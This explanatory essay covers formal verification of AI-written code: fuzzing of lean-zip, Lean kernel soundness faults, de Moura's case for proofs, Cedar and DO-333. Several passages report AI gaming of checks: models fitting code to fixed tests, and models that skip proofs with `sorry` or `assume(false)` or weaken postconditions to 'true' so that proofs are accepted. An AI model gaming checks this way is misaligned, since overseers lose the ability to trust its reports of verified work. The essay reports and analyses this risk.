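In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had another Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip. To avoid discouraging the agent, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, which would have shown that the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using AFL++ and tools that detect memory errors. The fuzzers tested compression, decompression and the reading of archives (files that bundle other files) in 105,823,818 runs. Four inputs caused crashes, which kirancodes traced to two faults.

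| Fault | Location | Relation to the proof | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the size stated in an archive | lean-zip's archive reader | Unproved code | The program runs out of memory and stops |
| Allocating too small a block of memory | Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program | Outside the proof, which assumes that the runtime works | The program writes past the end of the block |

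A 156-byte archive can trigger either fault. If the archive lists the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip requests that much memory without first comparing the listed size with the file's real size, as the ordinary `unzip` program does. If the listed size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The total, 2⁶⁴ + 23, is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them.

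The fuzzers found no fault in proved code. The archive reader had no theorems. Neither de Moura nor kirancodes says how many lines of lean-zip the proofs left uncovered. kirancodes compares the result with CompCert, a C compiler that people wrote and verified. When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, they found faults in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

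The 105 million fuzzing runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than their number suggests. The fuzzing checked for crashes and memory errors but did not compare outputs, so it could not have detected a wrongly decompressed byte. Lean's design also prevents most memory errors, even in programs without theorems. The archive reader had no memory errors of its own, although it passed on the number that exposed the fault in the runtime. kirancodes did not fuzz the original C library under the same conditions, so the results cannot be compared directly with human-written code.

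### Faults in the proof checker

The kernel must also be correct. In July 2026, the release notes of Lean (2026) reported a fault that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as proved, even a false one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and used it to produce a very short, invalid proof of the theorem that the kernel accepted.

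Independent checkers reduce this risk, much as a second compiler does in differential testing. The checker nanoda, written in Rust, did not have the kernel's July fault. But it had a different fault at the time, and the researcher who found the kernel's fault showed that a single proof could exploit both.

An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger an error in the prover by accident. The newsletter Computer Things says such errors are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. The risk may be greater with a model that has learned to do whatever gets its proofs accepted. For example, Lean's `sorry` and Verus's `assume(false)` let an author skip part of a proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to block both, and also had to stop models from replacing a postcondition with "true".

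### The case for proof

De Moura argues that a model can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, while a proof covers all inputs and so "cannot be gamed". His example is Claude's C Compiler, which he expected not to generalise, though Regehr's repairs later cast doubt on that prediction. The general argument is sound for a fixed specification and a correct checker, but code can still satisfy an incomplete specification without doing what was intended. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

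His stronger argument is that models are making proofs cheaper. Few companies could afford them when specialists had to write every line. The June slides from Lean describe a 39,000-line proof about part of Move, a language for cryptocurrency programs. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore completed it with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in 27 working days, compared with the slides' estimate of five to six months without AI. People still had to supply the new proof strategies.

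De Moura also suggests a practical way to write specifications. A person and a model first write a slow program that is simple enough to be obviously correct. The model then writes a fast program and proves that the two always agree. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining item. If it mistakenly returned an empty list, a reviewer would probably notice.

Amazon uses part of this method for Cedar, a language for access rules. According to Pant, a Lean model defines the correct behaviour, the production code is in Rust, and about 100 million random tests a night compare the two. If the tests are independent, a night with no disagreements puts the disagreement rate below about one in 33 million for inputs from the test generator. Theorems about the model apply to the Rust code only as far as the two agree. Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean, can close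 this gap, but its users then have to trust the translation. Microsoft uses it to verify its cryptographic library.

### Hardware, timing and missing requirements

A proof normally assumes an idealised machine in which memory keeps its contents, the compiler translates the program correctly and nothing stops the program halfway. Even if a developer proved that the money transfer in the SQLite example always preserves the total, a crash in autocommit mode could still lose a payment. De Moura proposes a version of SQLite with a proof that covers every possible crash point. That is feasible in principle, but someone must first specify what a crash can do.

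The specification usually leaves out speed too. A proof that `ptx` prints the right lines would not rule out the slow algorithm that made Claude's version hang. A proof also doesn't supply requirements that nobody wrote, such as the drone's missing rule about stale data.

### Proof in place of tests under DO-333

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement that RTCA published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers use proofs as evidence for some objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. For example, a developer could prove that the drone's range check accepts every value from 1 to 20 kilometres and rejects every other value, instead of testing values on either side of each limit.

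The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developers must also justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they must show that it still holds after compilation or analyse the compiled program.

Structural coverage makes little sense for a requirement that developers verify without running the code, so DO-333 replaces it with other checks. Developers must show that the proof fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program has no unintended data flows or unnecessary code. Checking that the requirements are complete should catch the incomplete sorting specification and the missing stale-data rule, but this check still depends largely on human judgement.

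DO-333 fits AI-written proofs better than the qualification rules fit AI-written code. If a checker verifies the whole proof, the developers can qualify the checker, which is a fixed program with a defined task, and presumably would not need to qualify the model. They would still have to verify any runtime that flies with the software. DO-333 still requires some tests of the compiled program on its target computer, because a proof about the code can't show that the hardware meets the proof's assumptions.
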